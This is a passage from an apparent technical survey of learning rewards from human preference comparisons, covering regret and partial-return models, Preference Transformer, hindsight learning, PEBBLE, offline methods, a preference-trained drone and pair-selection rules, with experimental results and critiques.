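where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The difference $Q^*-V^*$ is the advantage of the action, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Buying a lottery ticket at bad odds has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins.

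Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the difference in partial return between two clips of equal length, but in a task that ends at a goal it can reverse what the agent should do. If the corridor gave +1 per step instead of −1, the best policy would be to stay away from the goal forever. Regret-based labels can distinguish these two rewards, unlike labels based on partial return, because regret depends on the best behaviour, which differs between them. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based labels always determine which policies are optimal.

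They also show that error-free answers can make partial return less informative. Suppose an agent can accept or decline a gamble with even odds. A person who always picks the higher total ranks a win above declining, and declining above a loss of 10. Those answers are the same whether a win pays 11 or 9, but the gamble is worth taking only if a win pays 11.

### The delivery study

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues hired participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to judge a delivery van's routes on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination added 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either one ended the run. Each move subtracted one point on ordinary road and two on brick road. A coin added one point and a roadblock subtracted one. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts and drove the van through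 practice maps. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. The researchers dropped people who did poorly on a comprehension quiz or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 labels from 50 people.

| Model | Average cross-entropy on held-out labels |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Both models used the true rewards, multiplied by a constant fitted to the other labels. The regret model fits modestly better. Its loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, while the other model's loss of 0.62 corresponds to about 54%.

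In a more direct test, which used pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. So people consider where a clip starts and ends, at least when they know the rewards and can see the whole map.

Knox and colleagues then trained reward functions on the human labels. With roughly 180 labels or more, both the regret and partial return models always led to near-optimal driving. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often. Partial return had one advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had collected a second batch of labels solely to help it. Without that batch, the agents trained with the partial return model did worse than a van moving at random.

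The regret model is hard to compute, however, because it needs $V^*$ for the current reward estimate. That estimate changes with every training update, so an exact calculation would mean solving the whole task again each time. Knox and colleagues prepared a set of policies in advance and recorded how much of each feature, such as road or coins, each policy would encounter on average. For any new reward weights, they could then estimate $V^*$ from the best of these policies. Their version works for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Contrastive Preference Learning, a later method based on regret, avoids the problem by learning a policy directly.

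*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, examines what happens when people answer by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. Regret, like partial return, is a sum over steps, so the algorithm will fit the advantages and treat them as rewards. In the corridor, it would learn 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent that maximises these numbers still walks to the goal. But if someone moves the goal to the other end, the agent will walk the wrong way, while the true reward of −1 per step would still be correct.

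### Beliefs about what happens next

The regret model assumes that people know what the best behaviour would be. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people often want an AI system because they don't know this. They describe a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. In one clip the robot takes one step, to the left edge, and in the other it takes two steps. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end may well prefer the two-step clip, but someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that the robot would reappear on the right near the treasure, will prefer the one-step clip. If the grid doesn't wrap around, an algorithm that assumes the regret model and is given the true layout can explain the second person's choice only by inferring a large reward at the left edge.

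Their alternative is the bootstrapped return,

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T),$$

where $V$ is whatever the person believes the final state is worth. The algorithm learns $r$ and $V$ together from the labels. It can separate them because $V$ counts only for the state in which a clip ends, while $r$ counts for every step along the way. In the wrap-around case $V$ absorbs the false belief about the left edge, and the designer can discard it and train the agent on $r$ alone.

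Bootstrapped return and regret also differ in how they treat the starting point. Suppose clip C starts nine steps from the goal and walks two steps towards it, while clip B, as before, starts three steps away and walks two steps in the wrong direction. With correct beliefs, the bootstrapped return is −9 for C and −7 for B, so the bootstrapped return model predicts that 88% of people will choose B. The regret model predicts that 98% will choose C. Which prediction is better probably depends on whether viewers think they are judging the robot's behaviour or its situation. Christiano and colleagues asked their Atari labellers to judge the behaviour.

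Marklund and Van Roy prove that $r$ captures the person's goals if three conditions hold. First, some reward function represents what the person wants from complete, endless futures. Second, the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, even if the beliefs behind that imagined future are false. Third, in the imagined future, the starting point has no lasting effect on how often each state occurs, which rules out irreversible mistakes unless one adds artificial states to the model.

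The experiment used simulated people. Two of them wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but only one believed that the robot could pass through walls. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both, though it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 states, and about 17 times the number of human answers used to teach Hopper to backflip. Learning took even longer when the simulated people's beliefs about the future influenced their answers more. Comparing only clips that end in the same state solved this, because $V$ then cancels.

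The bootstrapped model is also safer if the designer is wrong about how people judge trajectories. If people judge by partial return, the model can still learn the right reward by setting $V$ to zero everywhere, but the regret model cannot adapt in this way. However, Marklund and Van Roy do not test how well bootstrapped return predicts people's real answers, so the case for it rests on the argument and the simulations.

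### Moments that count for more

Both alternatives still add up the rewards within a clip with equal weight. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) doubt that people do this, citing psychological work on how strongly remarkable moments affect judgements. A viewer may forgive an untidy run because of a good landing, or remember only a fall. The value of a moment may also depend on what came before it. In a double backflip, for example, the robot's mid-air pose does not show whether it is on its first or second rotation.

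Their model replaces the partial return with

$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t,$$

where $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the segment up to time $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, computes both. The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the rewards. After training, the weights drop out, and the agent learns from the $\hat r_t$ alone.

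Kim and colleagues labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs per dataset themselves and trained agents by offline learning. The table shows average scores. The robotic arm's score is the percentage of attempts that succeeded, and the others are on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level.

| Tasks | Standard reward model | History, equal weights | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
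| Hopper and a two-legged walker | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Robotic arm | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |

The maze result is impressive, but a later replication makes the walking results look less so. In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) retrained both models on the same human labels and got average scores of 78 for the standard model and 81 for Preference Transformer. Most of the original gap came from one Hopper dataset, on which the standard model scored 12 in the original paper and 64 in the replication.

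It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from describing people better. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with a program that labelled pairs by their true partial return, counting every step equally. Preference Transformer still did well, even though these labels met the standard model's assumptions by construction. Some of its advantage must therefore come from the network or from rewards that are easier to learn from.

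Comparing people's labels with the program's gives better evidence about how people judge. The two often disagreed on every task. In the maze, for example, people took into account which way the robot was heading, which the program's labels did not reflect, much as in the corridor example. The learned weights also rose sharply at moments that a viewer would notice, such as a turn towards the goal or the robot flipping over. With 300 labels, Kim and colleagues taught Hopper a double backflip, which an agent with a standard reward model failed to learn. This result supports using history, but it doesn't show that people weight moments unequally.

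### Good luck and good decisions

Gao and colleagues are concerned with a different error, which occurs when a person prefers a clip because it turned out well. In their example an agent can take a safe action worth nothing or a gamble that ends well 10% of the time and badly 90% of the time. The labels come from four comparisons:

- a winning gamble beats the safe action (twice)
- a winning gamble beats a losing one
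- the safe action beats a losing gamble

The standard loss gives every step in the winning clips the same push, so the decision to gamble gets as much credit as the win. Wins are also overrepresented, making up three of the five gambles shown. In 500 training runs, the standard model valued the gamble above the safe action almost half the time, even though it ordered the pairs correctly in every run.

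Hindsight Preference Learning lets the reward for a step depend on what followed it:

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t \mid \text{the next } k \text{ steps}).$$

The model can then learn that gambling is good if a win follows and bad if a loss does. An agent choosing an action doesn't know what will follow, so the method averages over the possibilities before training the agent:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[\hat r(s,a \mid \text{future})\big].$$

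A second network uses a large set of unlabelled trajectories to learn how likely each future is. In that set, losing gambles appear as often as they really occur. This consistently corrected the value of the gamble.

On the walking tasks with human labels, hindsight learning averaged 90, compared with 81 for Preference Transformer and 78 for the standard model. The biggest difference was in controlling a simulated hand that manipulates a pen. With trajectories recorded from people, hindsight learning scored 71, while the other two scored 11 and 14. With a second set of pen trajectories, the scores were 33, 12 and 14. Imitating the preferred clips, without any reward model, scored 36 and 31 on these two datasets. The other two methods therefore did worse than imitation on both datasets, and hindsight learning hardly improved on it on the second.

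Gao and colleagues and Knox and colleagues make opposite assumptions about luck. If one clip shows someone buying a winning lottery ticket and another shows someone sensibly keeping their money, the hindsight model allows for people preferring the win, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the decision to keep the money. The delivery study could not test this because nothing in it happened by chance. Gao and colleagues did not test it either, because they measured how well agents performed rather than how well the model predicted people's answers. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question.

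### Fitting people to the model

A designer might be able to choose a convenient preference model and get people to follow it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the delivery task. One intervention showed people each clip's partial return or regret. Another taught people to calculate one of these numbers, with examples and practice, then had them label clips without seeing it. The lightest intervention only replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (to encourage partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (to encourage regret).

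| Intervention | Target | People (treated / control) | Answers closer to the target? | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | no, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | yes, p < 0.01 | yes |
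| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | no change | yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | slightly, p < 0.05 | yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | slightly, not significant | yes |

Only training and rewording are practical, because displaying the number requires already knowing the reward. Rewording takes no extra effort, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe its effect as small. Training had a clear effect within the same task. In a new task, a spaceship on a different grid, the answers of people trained in regret matched regret no better than the control group's did. The trained group reported more trouble concentrating, which suggests that the calculation tired them. Training also had less room to help, because the untrained group already followed regret more closely than people trained in partial return followed partial return.

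In a version of the delivery task with random teleportation, rewording the question did not significantly shift answers towards the intended model. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it moved answers significantly towards regret. Wording evidently affects answers, but its effects are hard to predict.

These p-values probably overstate the evidence. The tests treat each label as a separate observation, although in the training experiment ten people per group supplied all 500 labels. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 participants in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment for poor comprehension or inattention. In the training experiment, they removed one of the eleven people trained in regret but nine of the nineteen in the control group, so the groups may have differed in more than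 their training.

Another objection is that the interventions change what the labels are supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the interventions change how people turn their goals into answers, but not the goals themselves. This is a fair defence of the experiments, since everyone learned the same rewards beforehand and the researchers could check the result against them. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the person's reward function, and a labeller trained to count immediate outcomes may stop reporting a concern that the designer needed to know about.

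Asking people without training them also influences their answers, because "Which path do you prefer?" leaves each person to decide what "prefer" means. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators changed their answers when they believed that a system would learn from them, and they regard preference labels as survey responses, which always depend partly on the survey. A more serious problem appeared in their own training experiment. People trained to judge by partial return did so more closely, but an algorithm that assumed partial return learned worse rewards from their answers than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to ambiguities in the partial return model, which remain even when people follow it more closely.

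## How is a reward model trained on comparisons and used to train an agent?

An agent needs a reward to improve, but a reward model can learn only from behaviour the agent has already produced. An untrained Hopper mostly falls over, so the first comparisons teach the reward model which falls are better but not how to judge a landing. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained the agent and the reward model together, and many later methods adapt this approach.

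### The loop

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts, the reward model predicts a reward for each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the predicted reward. The second takes pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person to compare. The third refits the reward model to the person's answers by minimising the cross-entropy loss. This slightly changes the reward that the policy is trained to maximise.

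The reward model changes during training, which influenced the choice of learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games. Both are on-policy methods, which learn from the current policy's experience and then discard it, so they don't keep learning from an outdated model's rewards. The researchers changed only one setting from its usual value, TRPO's bonus for varied actions, because an agent that has stopped exploring adapts badly when the reward changes.

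The person's answers also have to be spread over the training run. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy at the start. After $T$ time steps the rate of labelling had dropped to a fraction

$$\frac{2\,000\,000}{T + 2\,000\,000}$$

of its initial value, which is one half after 2 million steps and one fifth after 8 million. The early labels give the agent a usable reward to begin with, and the later ones cover behaviour that it didn't show at first. For Atari, the researchers also trained the reward model on 500 comparisons before the agent started learning. They wanted to reduce the risk that the agent would pick up a bad habit from an untrained model and never lose it.

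With only a few hundred labels, a neural network can memorise the answers instead of learning what they have in common. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks, each on a different random sample of the labels, and averaged their predictions. For each network, they held out about 37% of the labels as a validation set. They penalised large weights to keep the loss on this set between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio would have suggested that the network was memorising, and a lower one would presumably have suggested that the penalty was too strong.

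Before averaging, the researchers shifted and rescaled each network's rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. Comparisons don't determine the level or scale of the rewards, so without this step a network whose rewards had grown ten times as large as the others' would have dominated the average. The standard deviation was 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari, where the smaller value let them keep the learning algorithm's usual settings.

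The environments also had to be changed because they contained hints about the task. The standard robot simulations end a run when the robot falls over, so the agent can learn from the ending that falling matters. Christiano and colleagues removed these endings and added a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. Removing the endings also made the arbitrary level of the rewards harmless, because adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change which behavior is best if the agent can't end a run early. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score because the reward model could otherwise have learned to read it off the screen.

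### What the 2017 experiments found

The first test covered eight simulated robot tasks. For most of them, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the goal and then answered 700 comparisons. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so labelling a task took less than an hour. For reference, the researchers also trained some agents on the true reward and others on labels from a program that always preferred the segment with the higher true reward.

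With 700 labels, the agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. With 1,400 labels from the program, they did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it rewarded behaviour that usually leads to high reward later.

Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. Some of that advantage came from the researchers' instructions, which told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The evidence from human labels is also limited. Each task had only one run with them, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the eight tasks.

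Atari was harder, even though people answered 5,500 comparisons per game. With 3,300 labels from the program, agents matched or came close to those trained on the true reward on Pong and the shooting game BeamRider. Agents trained on the program's labels got near that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot without reaching it. Agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer labels from the program. The researchers mention mistakes, disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling as possible reasons. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

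Human labels helped on Enduro, a racing game in which the score goes up when the player overtakes. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it has little chance to learn what earns points. The labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the resulting agent beat one trained on the real score with a similar algorithm.

The researchers then taught behaviours for which no reward existed, labelling the comparisons themselves. Besides Hopper's backflip, they trained a two-legged robot to run forward on one leg with 800 comparisons. With 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. They demonstrated these results with videos rather than scores.

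Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were similar, they concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon save little money.

### Which parts mattered

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered, using labels from the program. The most instructive failure came when they collected all the labels at the start. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so the rally never ended. A reward model trained only on early labels has data only from a poor player and captures only part of the true reward. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that the model wasn't trained to evaluate.

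Segments also worked much better than single frames on the robot tasks. Longer clips gave the model more information per comparison but less per frame. Labellers needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length their answering time grew in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips in that range, which lasted one to two seconds.

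Choosing pairs on which the three networks disagreed did not always help, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

### PEBBLE

On-policy learning avoids outdated rewards, but it wastes experience. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, switched to soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them many times. SAC trains a network to predict the value of an action, using the target

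$$r_t + \gamma\, V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $r_t$ is the stored reward and $V(s_{t+1})$ is the current estimate of what the next state is worth. Suppose an early reward model gave +0.5 for leaning forward, and later comparisons changed that to −0.5. The buffer may still hold thousands of steps marked +0.5, which would keep teaching the agent to lean forward.

Lee and colleagues solved this by recomputing every reward in the buffer whenever the reward model changed. This takes some computation but no new simulation or answers from the person.

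Their second change came before the first comparison. An untrained agent twitches at random, and a person who sees two clips of twitching has little to choose between. PEBBLE therefore starts with a period of exploration, in which the agent receives the reward

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state among those already in the buffer. The reward is high when the agent gets into a position unlike any it has been in before. By the time the person is asked anything, the clips show a range of different movements.

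In most of the experiments, the teacher was a program with access to the true reward. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched SAC trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also tested Preference PPO, their version of the 2017 method built on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer on-policy algorithm. Preference PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons in some runs. Comparing each method with its own algorithm trained on the true reward was sensible, since PEBBLE could otherwise have done better just because SAC learns faster.

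On a four-legged robot, relabelling the buffer improved performance greatly, and the exploration phase improved it further. Exploration also helped Preference PPO on two of the three robots, so it can help without the rest of PEBBLE.

PEBBLE also matched the true reward on six tasks with a robotic arm, such as opening a drawer, but with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons. At four seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take a person about 56 hours.

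The agents needed far fewer comparisons when the researchers did the labelling. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, compared with 900 in 2017, and a four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg from 200. With another 200, a two-legged walker learned to use both legs, whereas an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward had earned a top score by walking on one. The backflip figures are only roughly comparable, because nobody scored either flip and the researchers decided when each was good enough.

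*SPEAR* (2026) criticises the common practice of testing with a program that knows the true reward, since the approach is meant to work without one. It instead uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to compare the clips. This removes the wait for human answers, but the model makes its own mistakes and queries to it are still not free.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

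Some agents cannot practise while they learn, for example because trial and error on the real machine would be dangerous or slow. Offline methods train these agents on previously recorded trajectories. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. People first compare some pairs of segments from the recordings, and a reward model is trained on their answers with the cross-entropy loss. The reward model then assigns a reward to every recorded step, most of which nobody judged. Finally, a standard offline algorithm learns a policy from the labelled recordings. The Preference Transformer and hindsight learning experiments followed this procedure.

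As with the Pong agent, all the labels come before the agent learns anything. The Pong agent failed because it then played in ways that its reward model hadn't been trained on. Offline algorithms discourage actions that the recordings don't cover, so the agent should stay closer to behaviour that the reward model was trained on. This limits how far the agent can improve on its data, and it doesn't help if the reward model is wrong about the recorded behaviour.

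With few labels, a reward model often gives good and bad steps similar rewards. On two tasks with a simulated walker, Yang and colleagues found that the learned rewards bunched together in the middle of the range, and agents that relied on them did much worse than agents with the true reward.

Their remedy is to do most of the learning before using any labels. From the unlabelled recordings, the method learns to describe each step by a vector $B(s,a)$. It also trains a policy that takes a second vector $z$ as an extra input, where each $z$ stands for a different possible reward. The comparisons then only have to identify the right $z$. If $b^+$ is the average of $B$ over the steps of the preferred segment and $b^-$ the average over the other one, the loss on a pair is

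$$\log\left(1 + e^{-z\cdot(b^+ - b^-)}\right).$$

The paper presents this as a way to avoid learning a reward model. That is partly a matter of terminology, since $z \cdot B(s,a)$ is a number for each step and the formula is the Bradley-Terry loss for those numbers. But the labels have to determine only a few hundred values, which leaves less room for memorising than a whole network does. The loss also has no misleading local minima in $z$. A vector description learned without a task may suit the actual task badly, so a further stage also adjusts it to the comparisons. Yang and colleagues report better results than earlier offline methods on walking, navigation and manipulation tasks, often with far fewer labels.

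A less drastic approach keeps the separate reward model but relies on it less where its predictions seem uncertain. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) train several reward models on resampled labels and label the recordings with the average of their predictions. They also train several estimates of the value of each action. Where these estimates disagree most, the method lowers the discount factor, so that predictions about the distant future count for less. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 100 with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 10 with 0.9. Together with a rule for choosing informative pairs, this gave good results on some robotic arm tasks with as few as ten comparisons.

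OPRIDE treats a lower discount factor as the cautious choice. This is correct only if rewards are positive, and the paper assumes they lie between 0 and 1. If every step gave a reward of -1, as in the corridor example, lowering the discount factor would make the uncertain actions look better.

### Acrobatic flight

The agents described so far all ran in simulators. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation and then flew it on a real 220-gram drone with four rotors. The drone performed the powerloop, a vertical loop repeated without a break. The policy receives the drone's position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, and sets the total thrust and desired rotation 50 times a second.

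The researchers also wrote a reward by hand that increased with speed around a circle and decreased when the agent left the circle's plane or gave jerky commands. They used this reward to train a reference agent and to generate artificial preference labels.

Their method, which they call Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), starts from Preference PPO and includes PEBBLE's exploration phase. Its main change is to make the reward at each step a distribution instead of a single number. Five networks each predict a reward for the step. The average of the five predictions is the mean $m_t$ and their standard deviation is the spread $s_t$. If the reward at each step follows a bell curve with this mean and spread, independently of the other steps, then the total for a clip also follows a bell curve, with

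$$M = \sum_t m_t, \qquad S = \sqrt{\sum_t s_t^2}.$$

The probability that the first clip's total is higher than the second's is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{M_1 - M_2}{\sqrt{S_1^2 + S_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. This $P$ replaces the logistic function in the cross-entropy loss. The formula is Thurstone's, but the spread has a different meaning. For Thurstone it described how a person's impressions vary, while here it measures how much the five networks disagree.

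For example, one 64-step clip might have a predicted total reward 0.5 higher than another. If the spread is 0.05 at every step, each clip's total has a spread of 0.4, and the predicted probability of choosing the first clip is 81%. If the networks disagree more and the spread at each step doubles, the probability drops to 67%, even though the difference in total reward is the same.

The assumption that the steps are independent is doubtful, because the same five networks score neighbouring steps that look almost identical. A network that predicts too high a reward at one step probably does the same at the next. If the errors were the same throughout the clip, the spread of the total would be 3.2 instead of 0.4. The model's estimate of its own uncertainty is therefore probably too low.

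The five networks could also become identical. As their spread goes to zero, Merk and colleagues' formula implies that $P$ goes to 1 for any lead, however small, so a single label that contradicts the model produces an enormous loss. They write instead that the method would reduce to the Bradley-Terry model. To keep the networks from becoming identical, they add a penalty that holds the average spread near 0.05.

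REC also gives the agent a random bonus at each step that tends to be larger where the networks disagree, which encourages it to try things the reward model is unsure about. The idea comes from a 2022 paper by Liang, Shu and colleagues on exploration in preference-based learning. Before each round of retraining, the researchers reset the network that did worst on the newest labels.

They tested the components one by one with 1,000 artificial labels, on the drone and a standard simulated walker. The table gives the best average score reached during training, with the standard deviation over three runs.

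| Training method | Walker | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 931 ± 12 | 432 ± 191 |
| Preference PPO | 719 ± 9 | 239 ± 158 |
| With Gaussian loss | 778 ± 66 | 281 ± 187 |
| With Gaussian loss and bonus | 829 ± 56 | 154 ± 174 |
| With Gaussian loss, bonus and resets (REC) | 815 ± 43 | 382 ± 81 |

On the drone, REC reached 88% of the hand-written reward's score and Preference PPO reached 55%. With only three runs per method and such large standard deviations, this gap could easily be due to chance, though Merk and colleagues present it as a substantial improvement. The walker results are more convincing.

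Merk and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the Gaussian loss and the bonus. That matches the results for the walker but not for the drone, where the bonus cut the score by almost half and resetting the worst network more than doubled the score. Resetting may matter more on the harder task, as they suggest, but these runs vary too much to tell.

Merk and colleagues then replaced the artificial labels with labels from one human annotator, who looked at 1,064 pairs and gave 1,000 usable answers. The whole process, including training, took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Although the annotator had designed the hand-written reward, their answers agreed with it on only 60.7% of pairs, leaving out ties. They conclude that a formula cannot easily capture what makes a loop look good.

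This is plausible, but the figure alone is weak evidence. The networks disagreed on many of the pairs, and those pairs are probably harder to judge than random ones. The researchers also didn't check how often the annotator would give the same answer twice. If the annotator did so only 70% of the time, an agreement of 60.7% would be much weaker evidence about the formula.

The policy trained on the annotator's answers flew the loop on the real drone without further training, as did the other three policies, including the one from Preference PPO. The flights are good evidence that behaviour learned from comparisons in a simulator can transfer to a real machine, but they do not show that REC is better than the standard method. The team also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons alone, without adjusting any settings. They suggest that non-experts could teach new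 manoeuvres this way, but this is untested, because the only annotator in the reported study was an expert.

Merk and colleagues also point out that viewers can't see thrust commands or energy use, so judging flights by appearance may produce ones that look good but waste energy. The camera angle may also bias the viewers' answers.

Other work on real robots has mostly tried to reduce the number of comparisons people must judge. Merk and colleagues mention robotic arms that start from a preference model trained on earlier tasks, and a four-legged robot for which a language model helps propose behaviours worth comparing.

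### Language models

Reward models for language models such as InstructGPT are trained the same way, but with different units. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the trajectory is the whole response. A person compares two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each complete response a single score at its end, so $d$ in the cross-entropy loss is the difference between the two scores. The learning algorithm then has to determine which of perhaps several hundred tokens contributed to the score. The problem in robotics that partial return and regret can predict different choices largely disappears, because both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end. Yu and colleagues also describe systems in which a language model supplies the comparisons instead of a person.

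## Which pairs should people compare, and how many are enough?

A thousand recorded clips form 499,500 possible pairs, and people can compare only a small fraction of them, so the training loop needs a rule for choosing which pairs to show. Hopper, for example, learned its backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

Drawing pairs at random is the simplest rule, but the reward model learns little from many of them. A useful pair is one where the person can tell which clip is better and the model can't. Early in training, both clips may show similar falls, so the person's answer is close to random. Later, a random pair may show a clean flip and a fall. The person can easily choose between them, but the reward model may already give that choice a probability of 99%, so the correction is only 0.01.

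### Choosing pairs by disagreement

Many methods train several reward networks, and the spread of their predictions shows where the labels collected so far leave the reward uncertain. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) describes how disagreement sampling uses this spread. A program draws segments at random from the agent's stored experience, and each network predicts how likely the person is to prefer one segment of a pair to the other. The person then compares the pairs for which these predictions have the largest variance.

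Entropy sampling instead picks the pairs whose average prediction is closest to 50%. A third rule, expected information gain, estimates how much the answer would reveal about which network is right. If the networks are equally plausible and network $m$ gives the first clip a probability of $P_m$, the gain is

$$H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(P_m), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

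where $M$ is the number of networks and $\bar P$ is their average prediction. The first term measures how uncertain the answer is when all the networks count equally. From this the formula subtracts the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if one knew which network was right.

Suppose three networks score two candidate pairs. One pair shows two similar falls. The other shows a high flip with a stumble and a low flip with a clean landing.

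| | Two falls | Two flips |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1: probability that the first clip wins | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Network 2 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Network 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Entropy of the average (bits) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.005 | 0.36 |

Entropy sampling would choose the falls, where all three networks predict something close to a coin toss. Disagreement sampling and information gain both choose the flips. The probability that network 3 is the right one drops from 33% to 10% if the person prefers the high flip, and rises to 76% if they prefer the low one.

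The evidence on disagreement sampling is mixed. Metcalf and colleagues used it because it had reliably produced the best policies in an earlier benchmark, but in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues it made performance worse on some tasks. Three networks give only a rough estimate of uncertainty. They may also disagree about strange clips that have little to do with the task, and the pairs they disagree about most may be nearly identical to each other.

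### Pairs that people can tell apart

Another problem, according to Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *SENIOR*, is that a clip in which a robot arm barely moves may rank high on uncertainty even though it teaches little about the task and a person may well label it wrongly. Their method therefore chooses pairs by the movement in the clips instead of the reward networks' predictions.

The method starts from randomly drawn pairs and estimates how densely the positions of the robot's hand cluster within each clip. A hand that stays in one place produces a high density, so the method keeps the 30% of pairs with the lowest densities, which have the most movement. It then finds the main axis of movement in each clip and selects the pairs whose axes have the lowest cosine similarity, so that the two clips should look clearly different.

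The main axis in this last step comes from principal component analysis, which determines a line but not which way the hand moved along it. As printed, the formula could therefore give two nearly identical movements a cosine of −1, the most different score possible, unless the software fixes the sign.

Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six simulated tasks with a robot arm, such as opening a door. They allowed 250 comparisons on four tasks and 1,000 on the other two. Adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised its average success rate from 53% to 86%. Adding it to Meta-Reward-Net raised the rate from 54% to 97%. Meta-Reward-Net also adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting value estimates fit the labels. The best competing method reached 70%.

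SENIOR also gives the agent a bonus for visiting positions that are common in the labelled clips but rare in its recent experience, so these gains don't come from pair selection alone. When Ni and colleagues tested pair selection and the bonus separately, each improved on Meta-Reward-Net, and the agent learned fastest with both.

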